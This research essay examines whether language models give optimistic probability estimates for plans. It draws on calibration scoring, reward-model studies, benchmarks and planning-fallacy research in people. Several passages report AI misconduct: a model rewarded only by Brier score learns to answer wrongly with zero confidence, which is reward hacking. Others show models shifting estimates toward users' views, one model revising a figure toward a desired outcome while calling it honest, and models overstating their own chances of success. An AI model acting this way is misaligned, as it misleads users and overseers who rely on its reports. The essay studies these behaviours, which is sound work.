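Suppose the evidence supports a probability *p* that a migration will finish on time, and the model states *q*. The Brier score is (1 − *q*)² if the migration finishes on time and *q*² if it doesn't, so the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

The derivative of this expression with respect to *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), which is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when *q* is above it, so the expected score is lowest at *q* = *p*. If *p* is 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.24 and stating 0.75 gives 0.2625.

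Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), a forecaster who believed the probability was 0.6 would expect a penalty of 0.48 for stating 0.6 but only 0.40 for stating 1.

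A Brier score affects what a model learns only if developers use it in training. Even then, it doesn't reward a model for succeeding when the model can influence the outcome. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained small models to answer questions and state their confidence. With the Brier score as the only reward, one model ended up answering almost every question wrongly, because a wrong answer with zero confidence earns a perfect score. The researchers then added one point for each correct answer. Under this reward, a model that accurately stated its chance *p* of being right had an expected reward of *p*², so improving its answers always increased its reward. The model was then about as accurate as one rewarded only for correct answers, and its confidence was well calibrated. If developers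 rewarded plans only for the accuracy of their estimates, they might similarly get a model that writes hopeless plans and correctly predicts that they will fail.

### A toy model of approval

Now suppose that readers also reward plans for sounding promising. The simplest way to represent this is a bonus of λ*q*, where λ is the extra reward for stating 100% instead of 0%. The expected reward becomes

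λ*q* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*²

Its slope is λ − 2(*q* − *p*), so the best answer is *q* = *p* + λ/2, capped at 1. If λ is 0.3, the language model should add 15 percentage points to every plan's chance of success. A plan with a 50% chance gets 65%, and any plan with a chance of 85% or more gets 100%. Forecasts of outside events get no bonus in this setup, so the best answer for them is *q* = *p*.

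A much smaller bonus causes the same inflation if few plans are ever checked. Suppose readers reward every plan, but the Brier penalty applies to only one in ten because nobody learns how the others turned out. The best answer is then *q* = *p* + 5λ, so a λ of 0.03 inflates estimates by 15 points. Below the cap, the bonus inflates every estimate equally, so the model still ranks its plans correctly and a user who knew about the bonus could subtract the inflation.

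This is a toy model, and real training might not contain such a bonus. Readers might even prefer cautious plans, which would make λ negative. To find out, researchers could take a reward model, which is trained on people's preferences to score answers, and have it score copies of one plan that differ only in the stated chance of success. If the score rose with the stated chance, even for plans that later failed, the reward would contain a bonus for promising more. Researchers would then need to train one model with this reward and another with the bonus removed, and see whether only the first inflated its estimates.

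In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on ordinary answers. They added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of an answer and a score of 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently rated the confident copy higher, even when people had rejected the answer. Language models' stated confidence was also higher after training on human preferences than before.

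The incentive may come more from a penalty for expressing doubt than from a bonus for promising more. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. Human raters were also biased against hedging, but not in favour of certainty. With rewards like these, "six weeks" would score higher than either "certainly six weeks" or "probably six weeks".

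Some developers have used user approval directly in training. OpenAI reported that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. This isn't evidence that users gave more thumbs-up ratings to plans with higher stated chances of success.

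Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how to predict what such a reward will do. When training pushes only weakly towards higher rewards,

change in a behaviour ≈ β × covariance of the behaviour and the reward

where β is the strength of the push and the covariance is taken over answers that the model already gives before this training. The researchers applied this to agreement with users' false beliefs. They found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this changed behaviour in every set-up they tried. The formula also works for other behaviours, including the chance of success that a model states. In that case the comparison has to hold the plan fixed, because better plans deserve both higher estimates and higher rewards.

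A plan's estimates could be too high simply because nothing in training corrected them, so inflated estimates alone wouldn't show that training rewarded overestimating. When Tan and colleagues rewarded models only for correct answers, stated confidence had no effect on the reward, but the models were still generally more overconfident than those trained with rewards that also scored confidence.

### Paired questions about success and failure

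Common calibration measures, like the Brier score, don't show the direction of errors, so they can miss an optimistic bias. A test that mixes good and bad events can hide this bias entirely. Suppose a model gives each of 50 good events a 50% chance, and 20 happen. It also gives each of 50 bad events a 50% chance, and 30 happen. The model is 10 points too optimistic about both kinds, but half of all the events happen, so it looks perfectly calibrated.

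Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried to measure such a tilt without waiting for outcomes. They wrote 60 short scenarios about everyday life, study, business, health habits, public policy and projects at work. For each one they asked a model for the chance of success, such as a student passing an exam, and in a separate prompt for the chance of failure. They then averaged a measure they call Skew:

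Skew = success answer − (100 − failure answer)

If a model gives success a 70% chance and failure a 40% chance, the second answer implies a 60% chance of success, so Skew is +10. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive Skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic.

By this measure, 14 of the 16 models tested were optimistic, with scores from +4.2 (Google's Gemini Pro 3.1) to +16.6 (Zhipu's GLM-4.7-flash). The two pessimistic models were Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), while Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored +10.0 overall and +13.7 on projects at work, its highest score on any subject.

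Skew disappeared in 15 further scenarios that stated the base rate, for example that a programme accepts 25% of applicants. Every model repeated the stated figure, and the average offset was zero. This suggests that a planner should give the model any available records of similar projects, though repeating a number is easier than adjusting it for a particular migration. Warning GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be optimistic lowered its average estimate by 3.6 points, which Cho and Koshiyama treat as removing about a third of its Skew.

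The study tested what further training contributes by comparing eleven base models, which have only learned to continue text, with the chat models developers made from them.

| Model | Skew of base model | Skew of chat model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
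| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Further training lowered Skew in all five Qwen models (from Alibaba) and raised it in all four Llama models (from Meta). If approval pushed every company's models towards promising answers, and Skew measured this, Skew should have risen in both families. Cho and Koshiyama suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that Meta's rewards put more weight on helpfulness and Alibaba's on truthfulness. Some comparisons are also unreliable, because only about 60% of the answers from the two Llama-3.1 base models and 11% of those from the Mistral base model were in a usable format.

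### Optimism or overstatement

A more basic problem with reading Skew as optimism is that it stays the same if the success and failure answers swap places, because the formula simplifies to their sum minus 100. A model that gives success 70% and failure 40% has a Skew of +10, as does a more pessimistic model that gives success 40% and failure 70%. A positive Skew means that the two answers add up to more than 100%, which could happen because a model overstates the probability of whichever outcome the question names, good or bad.

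Cho and Koshiyama report the answers about success and failure separately for six models, in a smaller set of runs. Averaging the stated chance of success with the chance of success implied by the failure answer gives a rough single estimate for each model.

| Model | Success answer | Failure answer | Skew | Combined chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 51% |
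| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47% |

The combined estimates are all between 46% and 51%. Sonnet's is slightly more optimistic than Gemini Pro's, even though Skew rates Sonnet as the most pessimistic model and Gemini Pro as optimistic. Cho and Koshiyama describe GPT-5.4-mini's result as inflation of both answers, not optimism about outcomes. Because the scenarios are invented, nobody can say which estimates are too high. Skew measures incoherence between two answers, so it can't replace a comparison with what happened.

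The results also depend on the kind of question. In a pilot with ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked seven models how strongly they would recommend a course of action and, separately, its alternative. Skew became negative in six of the seven models, ranging from about −13 to −70. These models tended not to endorse either option, which a general bonus for sounding promising would be unlikely to produce.

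Flattery doesn't seem to explain Skew either. Changing the person in the scenario from "a person" to "you" or "a close friend" moved the results by less than 2 points in the two models tested. But flattery would be most likely when the user describes the project as their own, and no version tested that.

### When the user speaks first

Forecasting tests usually put each question in a fresh prompt, but people often ask for a plan partway through a conversation, after saying what they hope for. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested whether an earlier message from a user makes eight older models more biased. It compared prompts with no earlier message, a neutral one, and one that showed a human bias such as the planning fallacy. The study paired each of nine biases in the user's message with each of nine measured in the model, and used 300 prompts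 for each of the 81 pairs.

They took their measure of the planning fallacy from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). In that test, a model allocates time to a project, once without any history and once after learning by how much similar projects overran. The model shows the planning fallacy, by this measure, if it changes its allocation too little. The test doesn't compare estimates with real completion times.

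Even a neutral message increased bias in seven of the eight models. On a scale where 1 is the strongest bias, Llama-3.1-8B's average score across all nine biases rose from 0.350 to 0.436. The average rose by only 0.019 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and fell by 0.101 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the planning fallacy alone, a neutral message raised the score by more than 0.08.

Replacing the neutral message with a biased one usually lowered the scores again, by 0.035 on average for Llama-3.1-8B. One explanation is that the models detected an openly stated bias and corrected for it. The exception was the planning fallacy, which biased messages raised further in all eight models. In at least seven models, a user who showed the planning fallacy also raised it more than a comparison built from users with other biases did. This evidence is limited because the researchers checked each model's result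 against only eight placebo comparisons, so it would rank first by chance about one time in nine.

Weerasekara and colleagues compared the sizes of the scores and ignored their signs, so some of the increase could come from models overreacting to past overruns. The scores also don't translate into days or percentage points of optimism. But they are a reason to doubt that an estimate from an isolated prompt will stay the same once a user joins the conversation.

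*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same probability question with and without a user's opinion. The seven forecasting questions included whether people will land on Mars by 2040. In one version the user claimed to work in the field and expected the event, and in another the user was sceptical. The researchers averaged 100 replies to each prompt and measured how far the estimate moved towards the user's view, as a share of the distance to 100% for a believer or 0% for a sceptic. Three of the models, including Anthropic's Fable and Google's Gemini, moved 22–34% of the way towards a sceptic but only 1–7% towards a believer. Starting from 40%, their estimates would fall by 9 to 14 points for a sceptic and rise by at most about 4 for a believer. The researchers chose questions that had already moved models in earlier tests, so the shifts are probably larger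 than usual.

A user's opinion can also be evidence, especially if the user works in the field. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) therefore added a condition in which a third party holds the same opinion. If the model's estimate moves further when the opinion is the user's, the extra movement is more likely to be flattery. They found this extra movement in tasks that included predicting how a conversation would end.

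Estimates can also shift for reasons other than flattery. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts in which a user mentioned a possible investment in an AI company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. The user would want the bubble to last in both cases, so flattery doesn't explain the difference.

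In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 estimated how many spots all living giraffes have, and a good cause would receive a donation if the answer was 40 million or less. The model started at 54 million and revised its estimate several times until it reached 36 million, repeatedly describing the estimate as honest. A model that favours a project's success might revise a schedule in the same way until it met the deadline. But the biases Betley and colleagues found were often small, and on the bubble question OpenAI's models showed no bias towards OpenAI.

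### Testing one model in both roles

A model that gives honest probabilities when its forecasts are scored can still give optimistic ones when a user asks for help. The toy model shows that training could produce this combination without any loss of forecasting skill. The experiments show that the same model can give different probabilities for the same event depending on what the user said. They don't establish that helping usually makes estimates more optimistic, since some of the clearest shifts were downward.

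A direct test would have one model write plans for, say, 200 tasks whose success anyone can check. In one fresh conversation, the model would be told that its answer will be graded with a Brier score, then asked for the chance that an unnamed team following the plan will succeed. In another, a user would ask for help with the same plan and for its chance of success. Other versions would mention that a third party or the user hopes the plan will succeed, as in *BASIL*. Half of the prompts in every version should ask for the chance of failure instead, so that a tendency to overstate the chance of whichever outcome the question names isn't mistaken for optimism.

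The gap between the forecast and the helpful estimate would reveal a bias before anyone carried out a plan. To learn which estimate is realistic, an agent or a team would have to follow the plans without seeing either figure, so that they couldn't treat the estimates as targets. With 200 independent tasks, the standard error of the success rate is at most 3.5 percentage points, small enough to detect an inflation of 15 points.

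If the forecasts matched the outcomes and the estimates given while helping the user were 15 points higher, the model could produce more accurate estimates than the ones it gave the user. Asking for a separate forecast of each plan would then fix most of the problem. If both estimates were 15 points too high, changing how the user asks wouldn't help, and the error would more likely come from how the model assesses the work itself.

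## Evidence from people: forecasting skill and underestimated projects

People misjudge their own work even when they gain nothing by promising too much. Psychologists have measured these errors for decades, and other researchers have studied what makes people good at forecasting world events. If people who forecast well also planned realistically, it would be more plausible that the same is true of language models, since they learned both largely from human writing.

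### Late theses and ordinary errands

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis when they would submit it. The 33 who submitted within two semesters had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Only 29.7% of the students met their predicted date. The students had also predicted when they would submit if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. These worst-case predictions averaged 48.6 days, which was still too short, and only 48.7% of the students met them.

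The predictions correlated 0.77 with the actual times, so students who expected to take longer usually did. Nearly all the error was in one direction, since the predictions were too short by 21.6 days on average and the average error ignoring direction was 22.6 days. Adding three weeks to every predicted date would have removed the average bias, but it would also have made many good predictions worse, because a cluster of students missed by ten days or less while others were extremely late. Similarly, the worst-case estimates were too short by only 6.9 days on average, but their average error ignoring direction was 23.2 days, no better than that of the original predictions.

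Students were also overconfident about smaller jobs, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. On average, they were 74% sure of finishing their academic tasks by the predicted time, but 37% did, a gap of 37 percentage points. For other tasks, the gap was 27 points. Students who knew that the researchers would check their predictions were just as optimistic as the rest.

But students knew that projects often run late. In a classroom survey, they told Buehler and colleagues that they had finished about two thirds of their previous projects later than expected. The planning fallacy is puzzling because people are realistic about projects in general but optimistic about the one they are planning. The same students might have done well on a forecasting question about how many theses would be late.

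### The inside view and the outside view

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who named the planning fallacy in 1979, explained it by distinguishing two ways to make a prediction. Someone who takes the inside view works from the details of the project. For the billing migration, they would list the eleven steps, estimate each one and arrive at six weeks. Someone who takes the outside view looks at how long similar firms' migrations took. If those typically took ten weeks, the estimate should start near ten, even if nobody can say which step will cause the delay.

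Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud as they predicted when they would finish a school project. Plans for finishing it made up 71% of their thoughts, possible problems 3% and past problems 1%. When the researchers asked about an earlier project that had run late, the students gave more temporary and more specific causes than they gave for a friend's lateness. A student who blames a broken printer for last term's late essay may see no reason to expect this term's to be late.

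Another experiment tried to make students use their experience. Each of 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. One group just predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group recalled this too, then had to work out what finish date it implied for the tutorial and describe a plausible way they might end up finishing then. Later, 123 other students each predicted when one member of the first group would finish. These observers saw that student's prediction and also the student's plans, past record or both.

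| Who made the prediction | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error ignoring direction | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with no prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 days | 29% |
| Students who recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 days | 38% |
| Students who connected the past to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 days | 60% |
| Observers | 8.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 days | 68% |

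Remembering past tasks did little by itself. Connecting those memories to the current task removed the bias, but the predictions were no more accurate, because overestimates now balanced the underestimates. Buehler and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the memories mattered or whether imagining a slower scenario would have been enough.

The observers took the outside view more often, with almost half mentioning the other person's record, compared with 2% of the people making predictions about themselves. But the observers were too pessimistic and no more accurate. People in this experiment usually finished earlier than their records suggested, so the outside view gave dates that were too late. The observers and planners were also different people, so the experiment doesn't show how well one person does in both roles.

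Later studies disagree about whether predicting for others helps. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, 2008) reviews one in which people underestimated how long a task would take novices, and those with the most experience of the task underestimated most. A model that knows a lot about databases might make the same mistake when it plans for two engineers who have never moved a database.

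### Paying for speed or for accuracy

Brunnermeier and colleagues also review experiments that varied what people stood to gain. In one, by Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald, students practised on two anagrams and then predicted how long another would take.

| Bonus | Predicted minutes | Actual minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| For speed | about 4.1 | about 5.4 |
| For speed and for accurate prediction | about 5.8 | about 5.5 |

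The bonus for speed made students about a minute faster, but they expected to be more than two minutes faster. Adding a bonus for accurate prediction removed this optimism without slowing them down. In an origami experiment, rewarding speed also increased underestimation: the median student predicted 5.0 minutes and took 7.8, while students on flat pay predicted 7.8 and took 8.8.

When the researchers paid only for accurate predictions, students gave longer estimates and also took longer over the puzzle. Brunnermeier and colleagues point out that the best strategy then is to give a long estimate and work slowly enough to match it. Tan and colleagues' model did something similar when it learned to give wrong answers with zero confidence.

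Rewarding accuracy may not cure the planning fallacy in other settings. These students had just practised a task that took about six minutes, so they had good evidence of their own speed. Someone writing their only thesis has much less evidence, even if they badly want to be accurate.

Brunnermeier and colleagues argue that people are optimistic because expecting a task to be easy is pleasant. In their mathematical model, a job has two parts that require equal work on average. People who expect the second part to be easy are happier now, but they also leave too much work for later. If people get no lasting pleasure from having had an easy time earlier, average happiness is highest when they expect the second part to take a third of the work it really takes. The model correctly predicts the effects of both bonuses on students' estimates. It also predicts that more accurate estimates make people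 finish sooner, but this didn't happen in the anagram experiment.

### Honest optimism and strategic misstatement

Planners of large public projects may have other reasons to give low figures. In 1957 the Sydney Opera House was supposed to cost $7 million and open early in 1963. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, distinguishes honest optimism, in which planners believe their estimates, from strategic misstatement, in which they knowingly give overly favourable figures to win approval.

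An overrun alone doesn't show which of these caused it, but they call for different remedies. Seeing records of similar projects may help an honest optimist, but a strategic planner may already know those records, so a sponsor would need an independent estimate or a penalty for misleading figures. The students' errors look honest, since they had no funding to win and were just as optimistic when they knew someone would check.

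Forecasting scores are a particularly poor guide to whether planners deliberately misstate their estimates. A planner who knows that a railway will cost twice the published figure could still forecast the cost of other people's railways very well. Similarly, a language model trained to please its readers could forecast accurately and still give them unrealistically optimistic plans.

### What makes a good forecaster

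The best evidence on forecasting skill comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that entered a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed two years of forecasts by 743 people on 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. Their average score was 0.30 on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). Giving every possible answer the same probability would have scored 0.53.

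| Characteristic | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| More forecasts per question (updating) | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| More time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Intelligence | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

The researchers trained people to take the outside view and warned them against wishful thinking. They assigned training and teams at random, so the results suggest that people can learn to forecast better by using the kind of evidence that Buehler's students neglected.

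Updating had the largest correlation with accuracy, but that advantage disappeared when Mellers and colleagues counted only each person's first forecast on a question. A plan that a manager approves before work begins is more like a first forecast than one revised every week. Updating therefore helps earn a good tournament score but won't make the original plan more realistic, although it should help a team that keeps re-estimating its finishing date.

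Forecasting skill was fairly general within the tournament. The researchers picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, and the two groups' scores on later questions still differed by more than half a standard deviation on average. People who did well on one region of the world, question format or time span also tended to do well on others. This counts against the idea that good scores come only from luck or narrow knowledge.

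But every question was about politics or economics, not about when the forecasters would finish their own work. The forecasters also received regular feedback, on an average of 121 questions each. Few people complete 121 projects in two years, let alone compare each one with a written estimate, so they have far fewer chances to learn from their planning mistakes.

### Whether the same people do both well

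No study seems to have compared people's accuracy in a forecasting tournament with errors in plans for their own work. The closest evidence comes from *Managerial Miscalibration*, in which Ben-David, Graham and Harvey surveyed financial executives, mostly finance chiefs of American companies, for ten years. The executives gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. The ranges were much too narrow, since only 36% of the actual returns fell inside them.

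In one survey, 331 executives who gave ranges for the stock market's return also gave an 80% range for the return on their own firm's investments that year. Those with narrower ranges for the market tended to give narrower ranges for their firm. After adjusting for industry and for optimism about the market, a market range narrower by one standard deviation went with a firm range narrower by 0.42 standard deviations, or 0.29 when the market forecast covered ten years. Among the 214 executives most involved in investment decisions, the corresponding figures were 0.45 and 0.38.

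This is evidence that some habits of judgement carry over from outside events to a person's own projects. However, Ben-David and colleagues compared the widths of the ranges, not the errors in the project forecasts, because they couldn't observe the projects' returns. A narrow range could be right for a firm with steady business, and some people may write narrow ranges whatever the question. The result doesn't show whether people who are too optimistic about the market are also too optimistic about their own investments. Even if 0.42 were a simple correlation between the two kinds of error, one would explain only about 18% of the variance in the other.

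*Judgemental probability forecasts for personal and impersonal events* (1989) asked people how likely various events were in the next four weeks. People forecast personal events for themselves, personal events for their peers, and world events. The study found some evidence that individuals differed consistently in their forecasts. How controllable and how desirable an event seemed had different effects on the three types of forecast. Both findings could plausibly apply to plans too, but a personal event is not necessarily a planned project.

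A forecasting tournament could, with little extra work, test whether better forecasters plan more realistically by asking participants to predict when they will finish several tasks of their own. With 85 people, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between forecasting scores and planning errors. The researchers should record whether people finished each task earlier or later than they predicted, and check whether forecasting scores still predict planning errors among people of similar intelligence.

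### What carries over to language models

Language models don't get tired or put off work until a deadline approaches, so some causes of human lateness shouldn't affect them. In Buehler's study, students with deadlines for their academic tasks predicted they would finish in 5.9 days on average, but took 11.0. The deadlines were 12.9 days away on average, and actual times correlated 0.82 with them. Much of the delay was probably time spent on other things, which an agent that starts at once and works until it finishes would avoid. But a plan for two human engineers still has to allow for their delays.

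Models also learned to plan from human plans. Many of those plans include a schedule written before the work began, but probably far fewer record how long the work took. A model that imitates them could reproduce human optimism even if it lacks whatever causes that optimism in people. Its training data also covers many late projects, but that may not correct the optimism, because the students knew about late projects too. Writing out a plan step by step encourages the inside view, whether a person or a model writes it.

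Agents tend to overestimate how long they will take, and people sometimes do too. In a study that Brunnermeier and colleagues review, people overestimated the time they would need for four out of five short tasks, which included buying a stamp and sorting a pack of cards. The direction of the error may therefore depend on the length of the task as well as on who does it.

Researchers could adapt the tutorial experiment for models. They could show a model how long ten earlier migrations took, ask when the current project would finish if it took a typical amount of time, and ask how that might happen. They would then ask for the model's own estimate. With students, this procedure removed the bias but left the average error as large as before, so a test on models would need to measure both bias and average error.

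## Experiments in which models predict their own success

When a model writes a plan that it will carry out itself, the plan implies that the model can do the work. Researchers seldom test this for whole plans, but they have often asked a model how likely it is to complete a task and then let it try. No other measure with results from many tasks comes closer to a plan's implied chance of success. These predictions, like the estimates in a plan, depend on the model's own abilities and choices.

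A stated chance of success leaves out much of a plan, including its steps, dates and costs, and runtime estimates need separate tests. Someone else has defined the task and written the checks for success, so the experiments don't test whether the model would overlook a requirement such as retraining the billing staff. Most of the tasks take minutes, and many are programming problems. A poor result is therefore more informative than a good one. If a model can't predict whether it will fix a single bug, there is little reason to trust its estimate for a six-week migration, but a model that can predict this may still plan badly.

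### Before, during and after the work

In the coding experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, agents running GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted each of 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that typically require changes to several files. Each attempt took up to about 15 minutes. A separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the attempt. At first it could read the code but not run or change it. It then saw the first agent's progress, and finally the finished patch.

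| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
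| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99%, so they could barely separate easy tasks from hard ones. The Brier scores for the models' estimates before the work were 0.33 for GPT, 0.77 for Gemini and 0.34 for Claude. Using each model's overall success rate as the estimate for every task would have scored better, at 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 respectively.

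All three models were slightly better at telling their successes from their failures before the work than after it, although they had less information then. But the 95% intervals are wide. GPT's AUROC interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and Claude's was 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. With so few successes per model, the data can't show whether the estimates were useless or moderately useful.

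Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a reviewing agent becomes more confident when a patch looks plausible. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the early estimate was a 45% chance of success because the agent thought it might not know the exact name of a setting. The reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82% after reading a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

The models' confidence fell during the work by about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. Claude's average estimate started above its actual success rate and ended up below it. Agreement between models was not a sign of accuracy either. Before the work, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

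Agents can judge some other kinds of work much better, at least once they finish. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models answer difficult questions using web searches and state their confidence at every step. Confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 at the end of an attempt, but no higher than 0.60 halfway through.

Li and colleagues attribute part of this difference to agents changing direction. On one set of questions, agents abandoned a line of search at least once in 87% of attempts, so their early confidence was often in an approach they later dropped. An agent's estimate of whether a written plan will succeed is similarly unreliable if the agent won't follow the plan. Agents changed direction less often on command-line tasks, where each action can have lasting effects, and their halfway AUROC on those tasks was between 0.66 and 0.78.

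### What rescaling can repair

Kaddour and colleagues corrected GPT's success estimates for finished patches with Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve that converts stated probabilities into corrected ones. This lowered the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and actual success rate among tasks with similar estimates.

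Suppose a model gives 50 tasks a 90% chance of success and completes 20 of them, and gives another 50 tasks a 60% chance and completes 15. Replacing 90% with 40% and 60% with 30% makes the estimates perfectly calibrated on these tasks. The first group still ranks above the second, so the AUROC is 0.55 before and after. As Li and colleagues point out, any correction that preserves the order of the estimates leaves AUROC unchanged. The corrected estimates have a Brier score of 0.225, barely better than the 0.2275 for giving every task 35%. A manager could use them to predict that about 35 of 100 such tasks will succeed, but would have little idea which ones.

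A correction also has to work on tasks other than those used to fit it. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, provide some encouraging evidence. They gave three models descriptions of command-line tasks, such as configuring a server, and asked each model to estimate its chance of success before starting. They compared these estimates with the results of up to 32 attempts at each task. One of the models, GLM-5.2, is a large model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and the other two are small enough to run on a personal computer. Each estimate in this table is the model's success rate plus its reported overconfidence.

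| Model | TBLite: success | TBLite: estimate | TBLite: overconfidence | Terminal-Bench 2.1: success | Terminal-Bench 2.1: estimate | Terminal-Bench 2.1: overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 points | 62% | 77% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 points | 32% | 56% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 points | 22% | 63% | 41 points |

Terminal-Bench 2.1 was harder than TBLite for all three models, and their estimates fell almost as much as their success rates did. The estimates evidently reflected the change in difficulty, even though they were inaccurate on both sets. Subtracting each model's TBLite overconfidence from its Terminal-Bench estimates would leave an average error of only 2 or 3 points. But the three models would need different corrections, and two sets of similar tasks don't show that a correction would work for a migration.

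GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident model, but it also succeeded most often, which left it the least room for overconfidence. Suvarna and colleagues report that the best systems complete 87% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, so even if one of them predicted certain success on every task, it would be overconfident by only 13 points. As models improve, their average overconfidence on a fixed set of tasks has to shrink, even if they get no better at judging themselves. GLM-5.2's Brier score on TBLite was 0.21, slightly worse than the 0.20 it would have scored by predicting its overall success rate for every task.

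### When failure costs money

An inflated estimate does more harm if the model acts on it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this with older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They first asked each model how likely it was to solve each of 1,140 short Python problems, with hidden reasoning switched off so that it couldn't work out a solution while estimating. Every model was overconfident, though most gave somewhat higher estimates to problems they could solve. Anthropic's more capable models were less overconfident, but OpenAI's and Meta's showed no such trend.

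Each model then received nine contract offers in a row, each to solve a Python problem, and could accept or decline each one. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The researchers chose the problems so that a model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. A model that accepted every offer would therefore break even on average, and one that accepted only the problems it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. Each model could see its earlier offers and results, and the researchers warned it that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence.

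Even by the ninth offer, every model's average estimate was above 50%, but some models still learned to make better decisions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and still made roughly nothing. Sonnet earned more because it became more selective, not because it got better at telling which problems it could solve. Suppose a model would break even by accepting all 100 offers. If it accepts only the 50 it ranks as most promising and solves 32 of them, it earns $32 and loses $18, for a profit of $14, with no change in how it ranks the problems.

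Barkan and colleagues also found that each model's decisions were roughly rational given its stated estimates. The models accepted offers above a fairly consistent threshold and were generally cautious about risk. This suggests that the stated probabilities reflected whatever guided the models' choices, and that the poor decisions came mainly from inaccurate estimates. For example, an agent that wrongly thinks it has an 80% chance of completing a migration may sensibly start one that it should have declined.

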